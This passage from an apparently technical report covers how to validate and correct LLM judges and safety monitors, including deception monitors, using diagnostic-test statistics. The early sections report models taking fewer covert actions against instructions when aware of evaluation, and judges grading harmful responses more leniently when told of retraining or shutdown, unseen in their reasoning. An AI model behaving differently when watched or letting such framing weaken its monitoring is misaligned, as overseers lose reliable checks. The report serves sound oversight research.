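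Recognising a test can change what a model does. *Xeno-Interpretability* also describes experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which models could take fewer covert actions against their instructions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated. Removing that reasoning could increase such actions. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that how well open models detect a test can differ substantially from how much detecting it changes their behaviour. These results concern models being evaluated, and don't show whether a model acting as a judge grades more carefully when it recognises a validation set.

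The closest evidence on judges comes from Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*. They had three judges assess the same 1,520 responses four times, once with a neutral prompt and three times with an added sentence about what the verdicts would lead to, such as retraining, shutdown or release to millions of users. The added sentences mostly made the judges more lenient. In the largest change, the share of subtly harmful responses that a version of DeepSeek-R1 called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Effects on openly harmful responses were smaller and less consistent.

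A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 relevant verdicts. Reading the reasoning would therefore not have warned anyone, unless the model had referred to the consequences in words that the search missed. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons moved towards leniency or did not move, and calculate that this would almost never happen by chance. Their calculation counts no change as leniency and treats the comparisons as independent, although the comparisons share judges and responses. The evidence for a general tendency is therefore weaker than the calculation implies, but the drop of nearly 10 points still matters.

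The experiment tested what happens when a prompt states consequences, not when a judge works out for itself that it is being tested. Still, if the prompt in real use mentions consequences and the validation prompt doesn't, validation may overstate how many harmful responses the judge will catch.

Blind tests should be easier to run on a judge than on a forensic examiner, because nobody has to produce physical evidence or make up a case. The developer can mix reference items in with real cases and send them through the same software in the same format. Tidy or artificial items might still be distinguishable from real cases, so it is better to draw some from real use and have people label them afterwards. The developer can also test directly whether declaring a test affects the results by running the same items twice, once with a statement that this is a validation test and once without. If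 the error rates differ, the figures from the declared test don't describe ordinary work.

### When to test again

The fourth premise is reasonable for cases that resemble the reference set, as long as the judge stays the same and nobody optimises against it. If any of these conditions stops holding, the developer needs new evidence. CLIA similarly requires laboratories to run controls after a complete change of reagents.

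| What happened | What to test before relying on new verdicts |
|---|---|
| A new model version, prompt, setting or output rule | The whole reference set, compared item by item with the old verdicts |
| A new language, subject, format or definition | Newly labelled items of that kind |
| Training or selection of the judged system with this judge | Newly labelled outputs from that system |
| Publication of the reference set, or its use in revising the prompt | Items that neither the judge nor the prompt writers have seen |
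| Failed control items, or an unexplained change in the share of flags | A labelled sample of recent cases, flagged and unflagged |

The first test takes little effort, so there is no good reason to skip it even after a small edit. The others need new labels, and a developer who releases a new model every few weeks may not be able to run a full study each time. A smaller set of control items can show when a full study is most urgent, but it has to be large enough to detect a change in the judge. Suppose a judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80. With 20 positive control items and an alarm at five or more misses, the developer has only about a 37% chance of noticing. With 100 items and an alarm at 16 or more misses, the chance is about 87%. The false-alarm rate is about 4% in both cases.

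Control items reveal only changes in the judge. If the judge stays the same and the real cases change, it will keep passing the old controls while making more mistakes in use. Developers therefore need to label a sample of recent cases from time to time, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

A certificate of validation would have to make these limits clear. STARD's 30 reporting items are a good model, because they ask for enough detail for someone else to repeat the study and to decide whether its patients resemble their own. For an LLM judge, the certificate should name:

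- **The use.** This covers the decision that depends on the verdicts, the exact definition of a positive case, and whether people will review what the judge flags.
- **The judge.** Zhang recommends publishing the judge model and the exact prompt. The certificate also needs the model version, the settings, the output rule and the treatment of unreadable verdicts.
- **The cases.** Readers need to know which systems produced the items, when, in what languages and formats, and how many items were borderline. This is the judge's equivalent of the factor space of a DNA method.
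- **The labels.** The certificate should say who supplied them, by what method, and whether those people had seen the judge's verdicts.
- **Earlier exposure.** The developer should disclose whether the judge could have trained on the items, whether anyone used them to revise the prompt, and whether the judge helped to train or select the systems it is assessing.
- **The results.** These should include the acceptance criterion, the full table of counts with ties and unusable verdicts, and separate figures for important types of case.
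- **The limits.** The certificate should list the changes that end its validity and give a date for the next check.

A certificate of this kind might cover one version of a judge, used with one prompt as a first screen for deception in English transcripts from two named coding agents. If the developer then trained one of those agents on the judge's verdicts, the certificate would no longer cover that agent, even though the judge had not changed.

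## Correcting for a judge's measured errors instead of setting a pass mark

A developer who only wants to know how often a behavior such as deception occurs may not need the judge to meet a pass mark. If they have measured how often the judge misses deception and how often it raises false alarms, they can estimate the share of transcripts that are deceptive from the share it flags. Epidemiologists have done this since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

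### The Rogan-Gladen formula

The formula starts from the equation given earlier for a judge's expected score. With the prevalence π in place of the true share of correct answers, that equation becomes

flagged rate = (Se + Sp − 1) × π + (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flagged 5.85% of 10,000 transcripts. The formula gives 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1.0%, which is the true rate.

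This works only if the specificity is right. Suppose the developer assumes 0.95, but the judge's real specificity on these transcripts is slightly different:

| Real specificity | Flagged rate | Estimate, assuming 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 6.84% | 2.2% |
| 0.95 | 5.85% | 1.0% |
| 0.96 | 4.86% | −0.2% |

An error of one point in the specificity can more than double the estimate or make it negative. An error in the sensitivity matters much less here. If the true sensitivity were 0.80 and the formula used 0.90, the estimate would only fall to 0.9%. If half of the transcripts were deceptive, overstating the specificity by a point would only move the estimate from 50% to 50.6%. The formula is therefore least reliable for rare behaviour, which many safety monitors look for.

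*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the same pattern in real data. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, and measured the judge's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw figure of 20% unchanged. The study published both raw and corrected figures, so readers can see how much the correction changes them.

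*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the judge's specificity for one film catalogue from three labelled items. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero, and the study kept the raw rates as its main result.

Sometimes a developer hasn't published enough information to apply the formula. OpenAI gave the recall of its deception monitor (84%) but not the specificity. The monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero, if every flag was wrong, to 2.5%, if every flag was right.

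### Counting the uncertainty in both data sets

In practice, sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a reference set. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate among the n items judged, and the reference set has m₀ negative and m₁ positive items. Lee and colleagues also add one correct and one wrong verdict to each count, so that a judge with no errors on a small reference set isn't treated as perfect.

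Suppose the reference set for the running example has 1,000 honest transcripts and 100 deceptive ones. If the developer counts only the sampling error in the 10,000 judged transcripts, the interval runs from 0.5% to 1.5%. If the developer also counts the sampling error in the reference set, it runs from 0 to 2.7%. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 1,000 honest transcripts and almost none from the 100 deceptive ones. A developer who wants a more precise estimate of a rare behaviour should therefore label more honest transcripts.

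Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 reference items. The corrected intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true score. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to judge votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The correction removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

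The developer could also ignore the judge and have people label a random sample of the transcripts. With 1,100 labels, the estimate in the running example would be accurate to within about 0.6 points. The corrected judge's estimate, with the same number of labels in its reference set, is accurate only to within about 1.7 points.

If the true rate is 50% and the number of judged items is unlimited, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85 before correction can beat human labels alone. The requirement is stricter at any other true rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

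### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels and the judge's verdicts together. For the running example, it has four steps:

1. Run the judge on all 10,000 transcripts.
2. Have people label a random sample of 2,000.
3. In the sample, subtract the judge's flagged rate from the true rate.
4. Add the difference to the judge's flagged rate on the other 8,000.

A typical sample would contain 20 deceptive transcripts. The judge would flag 117 transcripts, 18 deceptive and 99 honest. The true rate in the sample is 1.0% and the flagged rate is 5.85%. Subtracting the flagged rate from the true rate gives a correction of −4.85 percentage points. Adding this to the 5.85% flagged among the other transcripts gives an estimated deception rate of 1.0%.

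This method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but the labelled sample must have the same mix of cases as the rest. In a reference set that is half deceptive, the judge would flag 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too few. Adding that difference would wrongly raise 5.85% to 8.35%. The Rogan-Gladen formula can use such a set because it uses separate error rates for honest and deceptive transcripts. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

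The basic version of prediction-powered inference can also be worse than human labels alone. Here its margin of error is about 1.1 points, against 0.4 for the 2,000 labels alone, because the judge's many false alarms add noise. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = true rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that with the best weight, the judge never makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the best weight is only about 0.12, and the 2,000 labels give the same precision as about 2,230 labels would without the judge.

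### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also prove how much any correction of this kind can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If people label a random sample, and all verdicts are yes or no, no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

however many items the judge assesses. To double the value of the labels, ρ² has to reach 0.5. Dorner and colleagues prove that it can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. In that situation, the judge is worth at most a doubling of the human labels.

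Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers accurately. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 mistakes are all correct answers that it rejects. Half of its rejections are wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. The gain would be smaller if some of the 100 mistakes were wrong answers that the judge accepted.

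In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the gain mostly stayed below the limit, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it assessed. On MMLU the gain was often much less than double, and it passed double only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, but it stayed below double when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

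The limit matters most when a new model is better than every available judge. It is looser when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the labels can be worth up to four times as many.

The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample. When the behaviour is rare, using the judge to help choose the sample can save more labelling. In the running example, the developer could have people read all 585 flagged transcripts and a random 1,415 of the rest. With the same 2,000 labels, the margin of error would fall from about 0.4 points to about 0.2. The 0.2 figure is rough, because the random part would typically contain only one or two cases the judge missed.

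### Comparing models with one set of error rates

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct several models' scores. This works only if the error rates are the same for every model's answers, and they may differ simply because one model is better than another.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks models against its own answers. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets those 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. It therefore gives model A 95 instead of its true score of 85, and model B 85 instead of 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the models correctly answer every question the judge does, and more. The judge's sensitivity is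 0.94 on model A's answers and 0.84 on model B's, so one set of error rates can't be right for both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, ran a test with real models. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
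|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put the worse model ahead by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. A developer who looked only at that interval would have been confident in the wrong model. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at three times the true size.

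The cause was the denominator of the formula, Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags positive and negative items equally often has a J of 0. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In the running example J is 0.85. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Either the very low J or the large gap would have given a developer who checked reason not to trust the corrected figures.

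The mathematics result is more worrying in one way, because there was less warning. J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could have been due to chance. Yet the shared correction gave Qwen a statistically significant lead when the models were almost tied. A developer should therefore be suspicious of a small corrected difference even when the judge's error rates look similar for both models.

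Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) had already found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula for yes-or-no verdicts. PPI++ seems the better default when people can label a random sample of each model's answers. Fiedler's main case study covers only two subjects and two small models, so it can't show how often the sign is wrong. But a judge with a J of 0.09 is close to useless under any method, so correction still needs some minimum standard for the judge.

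### A regression with several annotated models

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimated models' scores and judges' error rates together. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and annotating five of those sets took an estimated 200 hours.

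Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote couldn't correct this leniency because most judges made the same mistake. Rejecting any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges labeled invalid worked better, and the largest error in any model's score was then 2.8 points.

The regression applies the Rogan-Gladen equation to each pair of feedback writer and judge, with the share of feedback the judge accepts in place of the flagged rate and the writer's true score in place of the prevalence. The 14 writers and 14 judges give 196 equations with 42 unknowns. The fitted values are those that best match the observed shares, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. The largest error averaged 15.8 points without human labels, and was 1.2 points on the sixth set when the other five were annotated.

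The 1.2-point error is a modest result. With only one set held out at a time, the "maximum" error is the average of six single errors. Five of the six writers had true scores between 92.8% and 95.4%, so ignoring the judges and guessing that each writer would match the average of the other five would have been off by only about 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, but only after people had labelled thousands of comments. It also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every writer, which Fiedler's results give reason to doubt.

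### Totals and single verdicts

All these methods correct the total without changing the individual verdicts. After the correction, the developer knows that about 100 of the 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, but not which of the 585 flagged ones are among them. As before, only 15% of the flags are right. The corrected total is enough for someone who publishes a deception rate, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to decide about one transcript or a developer who uses each verdict as a reward in training.

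Correcting a total also requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on the reference set as on the cases it judges. The rates can differ if the cases differ from the reference set in language, style or subject. With prediction-powered inference, the developer can meet this requirement by drawing the labelled sample from the cases themselves, but has to label a new sample when the cases change.

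### Abstention with a guaranteed error rate

A developer who needs reliable individual verdicts can let the judge abstain when its confidence is low. The difficulty is choosing the confidence threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets it so that the verdicts the judge does give will match the human majority at a chosen rate.

This method has a judge compare two answers and accepts its verdict only when the judge's confidence meets a threshold. To measure confidence, the method shows the judge examples of several people's preferences, one person at a time, and asks for a verdict each time. Confidence is low if the verdicts differ. The method then sets the threshold using about 500 pairs of answers with human labels. It starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it in steps. At each step, it counts the judge's disagreements with people among the pairs that meet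 the threshold and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate. It stops loosening the threshold when the next step would push the bound above the target.

For example, suppose we want 90% confidence that the judge's error rate is at most 10%, and the judge would answer 280 of the 500 pairs. It can then disagree with people on at most 21 of the 280, or 7.5%. The 2.5-point margin allows for the chance that these pairs understate the judge's true error rate.

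On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method answered 56% of the pairs. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the guaranteed rate of 90%. GPT-4 never met the target when it answered every pair. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, the method answered 63% of the pairs and again met the target 91% of the time. It was also cheap, because weaker models answered the pairs on which they had high confidence and GPT-4 handled the rest.

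The guarantee requires the labelled pairs to resemble the later ones. Jung and colleagues tested this with labelled pairs and test pairs from different models, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, though both sets came from Chatbot Arena.

The guarantee covers the average of all the verdicts given, so it can be meaningless when one label is rare. In the running example, a judge that calls every transcript honest would meet a 5% target without abstaining or finding any deception. A developer who wants to act on flags needs a separate guarantee for the flags. Dorner and colleagues add that abstention can bias comparisons between models if the judge abstains more often on one model's good answers than on another's.

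*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the method to factual questions. If the judge is uncertain whether an answer is correct, it searches the web and judges the answer again, abstaining only if it is still uncertain. The table shows the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that Qwen3-14B judged instead of abstaining, on two sets of questions.

| Highest error rate allowed | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
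|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

With a strict target, the judge answers hardly any of the harder questions, so people still do most of the work. Searching helps a good deal at looser targets. At a 20% target, it raised the share of HotpotQA answers the judge evaluated from 35% to 86%.

The average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, model and question set. It also did in a smaller test with search results from about three months later, when many of the web pages had changed. But the proof covers only a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, and the main experiments searched many pairs for the one that allowed the most answers. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that accounts for this search. In the main experiments, another language model decided the correct verdicts by comparing each answer with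 a reference answer, so the measured error rates don't include any mistakes it made.

### When confidence did not transfer

A judge can be confident for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to look at two versions of a web page and predict which had done better with real customers. The model voted 16 to 20 times on each pair. On the data used to develop the method, its unanimous predictions had a kappa of about 0.35 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.14 when it made a prediction for every pair.

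Dooskin then fixed the rules in advance and tried the unanimous predictions on 109 new cases. The judge answered 33 of them, about the expected share, but kappa was −0.10. It was right on 25 of the 33, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 31.

This result is inconclusive under the planned rule, because 33 predictions are too few. If the true kappa had been 0.30, the test would have had only about a 36% to 59% chance of detecting it. Dooskin works for the company that sells the system, so publishing the failure makes the report more credible. The result doesn't contradict Jung and colleagues' proof, because Dooskin's threshold had no guarantee.

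The result casts doubt on using a model's agreement with itself to measure confidence. An earlier run had made 31 of the same unanimous predictions, and all 31 matched. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from the panel carried about as much information as two independent ones, so unanimity mostly showed that the model consistently favored one answer. A proper test would need at least 140 unanimous predictions, which would take roughly 460 new cases with known outcomes because the judge answers only about 30% of cases.

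## Evidence about a judge when no known answers exist

All the methods for correcting a judge's errors need items with known answers, but for some tasks developers have none, or think they have none. Perhaps no expert can follow the proof that a judge has to grade, or nobody has caught a real case of the sabotage that a monitor should detect. Makers of diagnostic tests have the same problem with diseases that no existing test identifies reliably.

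### FDA's four cases

In its 2007 guidance, FDA gives different advice depending on whether a reference standard exists and whether a company can realistically use it.

| Reference standard | FDA's advice | Counterpart for an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Use it to estimate sensitivity and specificity | A program checks every arithmetic answer |
| Available but impractical | Use it on some of the subjects and adjust the estimates | Experts label a sample of the transcripts |
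| Not available, but experts could construct one | Have a panel fix the criteria, then estimate sensitivity and specificity against them | A panel defines a harmful answer and labels items by that definition |
| Not available, and nobody can construct one | Report agreement with another method | A developer compares two judges on work that no expert can assess |

Developers should check that a task belongs in the last row. A reviewer who cannot tell from a transcript whether an agent sabotaged a program may be able to tell after a week studying the code. In that case a reference standard exists but takes a lot of work to obtain. The correction by Lee and colleagues suits this situation if the labellers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements.

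A constructed standard has to be independent of the test under study, and FDA prefers that the panel finish it before anyone collects a sample. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used such a standard, the majority vote of 100 annotators on how two sentences are logically related. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because some of its labels come from language models, including a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude on factual questions, and testing a GPT or Claude judge against those labels would be partly circular.

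### Percent agreement

Without known answers, a company can only measure how often its test agrees with another imperfect method. FDA illustrates this with the 220 patients from its earlier example. The last column shows the truth, which the company would not know.

| New test | Comparison method | Patients | Patients who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
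| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

Without the last column, the company can calculate two figures:

positive percent agreement = 40 / 44 = 90.9%

negative percent agreement = 171 / 176 = 97.2%

The calculation is the same as for sensitivity and specificity, but it uses the comparison method's results in place of the truth. The test's real sensitivity is 86.3% and its real specificity is 99.4%, so this calculation overestimates sensitivity and underestimates specificity. The new test misses seven patients, and the comparison method misses six of them, so those six count as agreement.

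Like kappa, percent agreement changes with prevalence. Positive percent agreement in this example falls from 90.9% to 76.8% when there are four times as many healthy patients and the error rates stay the same.

Agreement between a new judge and an old one will be low if the new judge is much worse, but also if it is much better, because every old mistake it corrects counts as a disagreement. Low agreement therefore shows that the judges can't both be very accurate, but not which one is at fault. High agreement shows that switching judges would change few verdicts, but both judges could still be wrong about the same items.

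### Discrepant resolution

A developer might then try discrepant resolution, which means rechecking only the disagreements. In the FDA's example, the two methods disagree about nine patients, and a reference standard shows that the new test is right about eight of them. Some researchers would revise the table to match, which raises overall agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The revised table implies a sensitivity of 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, although the test detects only 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition.

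Nobody rechecked the seven patients that both methods got wrong. Even settling each disagreement by coin toss would raise overall agreement to about 98% on average.

FDA's remedy is to recheck some of the agreed cases too. Suppose experts examine all 49 patients with at least one positive result, along with a random third of the 171 who tested negative twice. On average they will find two missed cases in that third, which suggests six among all 171. The estimated sensitivity is then 44 out of 51, which is correct. The estimate is quite uncertain, though. The experts have about an 8% chance of finding no missed cases, which would give a sensitivity of 98%, and about an 8% chance of finding four, which would give 77%.

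### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

Comparing several judges' answers can, under strong assumptions, show how accurate each judge is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who record facts about patients when the truth is unknown. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority's answer for each item. It estimates how often each person departs from that guess, revises the guess to give more weight to the people who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call the underlying model a latent class model because each item belongs to a class, such as deceptive or honest, that nobody observes.

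Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out when the data contain enough information to estimate error rates. If two judges each give a yes-or-no verdict, there are four possible patterns. Their shares must add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent.

| | Two judges, two populations | Three judges, one population |
|---|---|---|
| Free observations | 3 + 3 = 6 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
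| Unknown prevalences | 2 | 1 |
| Unknown sensitivities and specificities | 4 | 6 |
| Total unknowns | 6 | 7 |

In both designs there are as many observations as unknowns, so it is usually possible to solve for all of them. With two judges, one of the equations is

share of items that both judges flag = π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

Multiplying Se₁ by Se₂ is correct only if the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Among truly deceptive transcripts, a miss by one judge must not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms on honest transcripts.

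The two-population design also requires that the populations have different prevalences and that error rates be the same in both. A developer might use transcripts from two models that deceive at different rates, which would meet the first requirement. They may not meet the second, because a judge can be much better at assessing one model's output than another's, as Mistral Large was in Fiedler's biology test.

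Every solution has a mirror image in which "deceptive" and "honest" are swapped. Choosing between them requires assuming that the judges are better than chance, meaning that sensitivity plus specificity (Se + Sp) is above 1. This condition is weak. A small model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) met it despite accepting 79% of wrong answers, because it accepted 88% of right ones.

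Hui and Walter tried their method on two tuberculosis tests, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In 362 sanatorium patients with tuberculosis confirmed by a laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates match these results well, but the comparison can't check false alarms because all 362 patients had tuberculosis. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests in their example were skin tests.

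### When judges share errors

If two judges share their errors, a latent class model can produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose three judges assess the 10,000 transcripts of the running example. Two have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 and make exactly the same mistakes, while the third is perfect. The model would estimate that 5.85% of the transcripts are deceptive, that the two matching judges never err, and that the perfect judge catches only 15% of deception. These estimates fit the data exactly, so a test of the model's fit would not reveal the problem.

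Latent class models can also give wrong estimates for real tests. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, analysed three tests on 200 subjects. They estimated a prevalence of 18.3% when they assumed the tests' errors were independent and 36.2% when they allowed for two of the tests tending to miss the same cases. They also cite a comparison of a latent class model with a reference standard, in which the model underestimated prevalence (42% instead of 54%) and overestimated the tests' accuracy.

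Adding judges provides more observations. Four judges give 15 free observations for 9 unknowns, which leaves 6 for estimating how the judges' errors overlap. But the FDA warns that different statistical models can fit the same data equally well and give very different error rates. It recommends reporting the range of results from several models.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without an assumption about how judges' errors overlap, the true share of positive items could be anything from 0 to 1 given the verdicts alone, however many judges vote. This is because judges whose votes are unrelated to the truth could have produced any pattern of votes. It doesn't help to assume that truly positive items get at least as many positive votes as truly negative ones do, because such judges satisfy that assumption too.

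Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. If a judge's sensitivity is at least a, its specificity is at least b, and it flags a share w of items, then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ w / a

In the running example, if we know only that sensitivity is at least 0.90 and specificity is at least 0.95, the prevalence of deception is between 0.9% and 6.5%. This range is wide, but it holds however much the judges' errors overlap. The minimum sensitivity and specificity still have to come from labelled cases.

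### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models make the same errors more often than they would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

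Shared mistakes limit how accurate a vote among models can be, as they did in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but a vote does not show which one.

For yes-or-no verdicts, two wrong judges always give the same answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same items. Researchers measure this with the correlation between the judges' errors, ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. A panel of k judges then carries about as much information as

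k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli calculated this for nine judges from seven model families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did the same with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Judges and task | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine judges, relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
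| Kohli: the same nine, RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues: ten judges built from five small open models, RewardBench 2 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, RewardBench 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In the sentence task, all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, but it did slightly better than the majority on another dataset.

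Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and asking them to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46.

The three frontier judges tested by Hossain and colleagues were 91% to 93% accurate, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the labels could explain part of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong, all three judges got those items right, and each erred independently on 4% of the rest, they would appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of nearly 0.5. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among the small open models, but those models err so often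 that a few bad labels make little difference. The frontier judges' measured correlation of 0.56 therefore probably overstates how often the best judges really share mistakes.

Forecasting has a similar difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions about events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters who all give an event a 60% chance will have the same error whether or not it happens.

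Combining different kinds of judge seems more promising than adding similar ones. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a frontier judge and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The best panel for estimating error rates may therefore not be the best for giving verdicts.

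Latent class estimates are therefore most useful when the sources of evidence fail for different reasons. For example, a developer could combine an LLM judge that reads transcripts with a program that checks which files an agent changed, though both might miss subtle sabotage. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes the equivalent problem in medicine, where a disease's severity can affect the sensitivity of every test.

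### What disagreement proves

If two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts on an item that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on a share d of items, their error rates add up to at least d, however their errors overlap, and at least one judge is wrong on at least d/2 of the items.

In Afrasyab's study of clinical answers, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed on about 33% of responses. Even before physicians reviewed any responses, this meant that at least one of the two models was wrong on at least 16% of them. The physicians' reviews were needed to show that GPT-5.4-nano was the main problem.

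*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to more labels. The user sets a minimum accuracy for each label, and a program checks every possible combination of counts of truly positive, negative and tied items. An alarm goes off if there is no combination for which all the judges could meet the minimums. If every item has a right answer, the alarm never goes off for a group of judges who all meet them.

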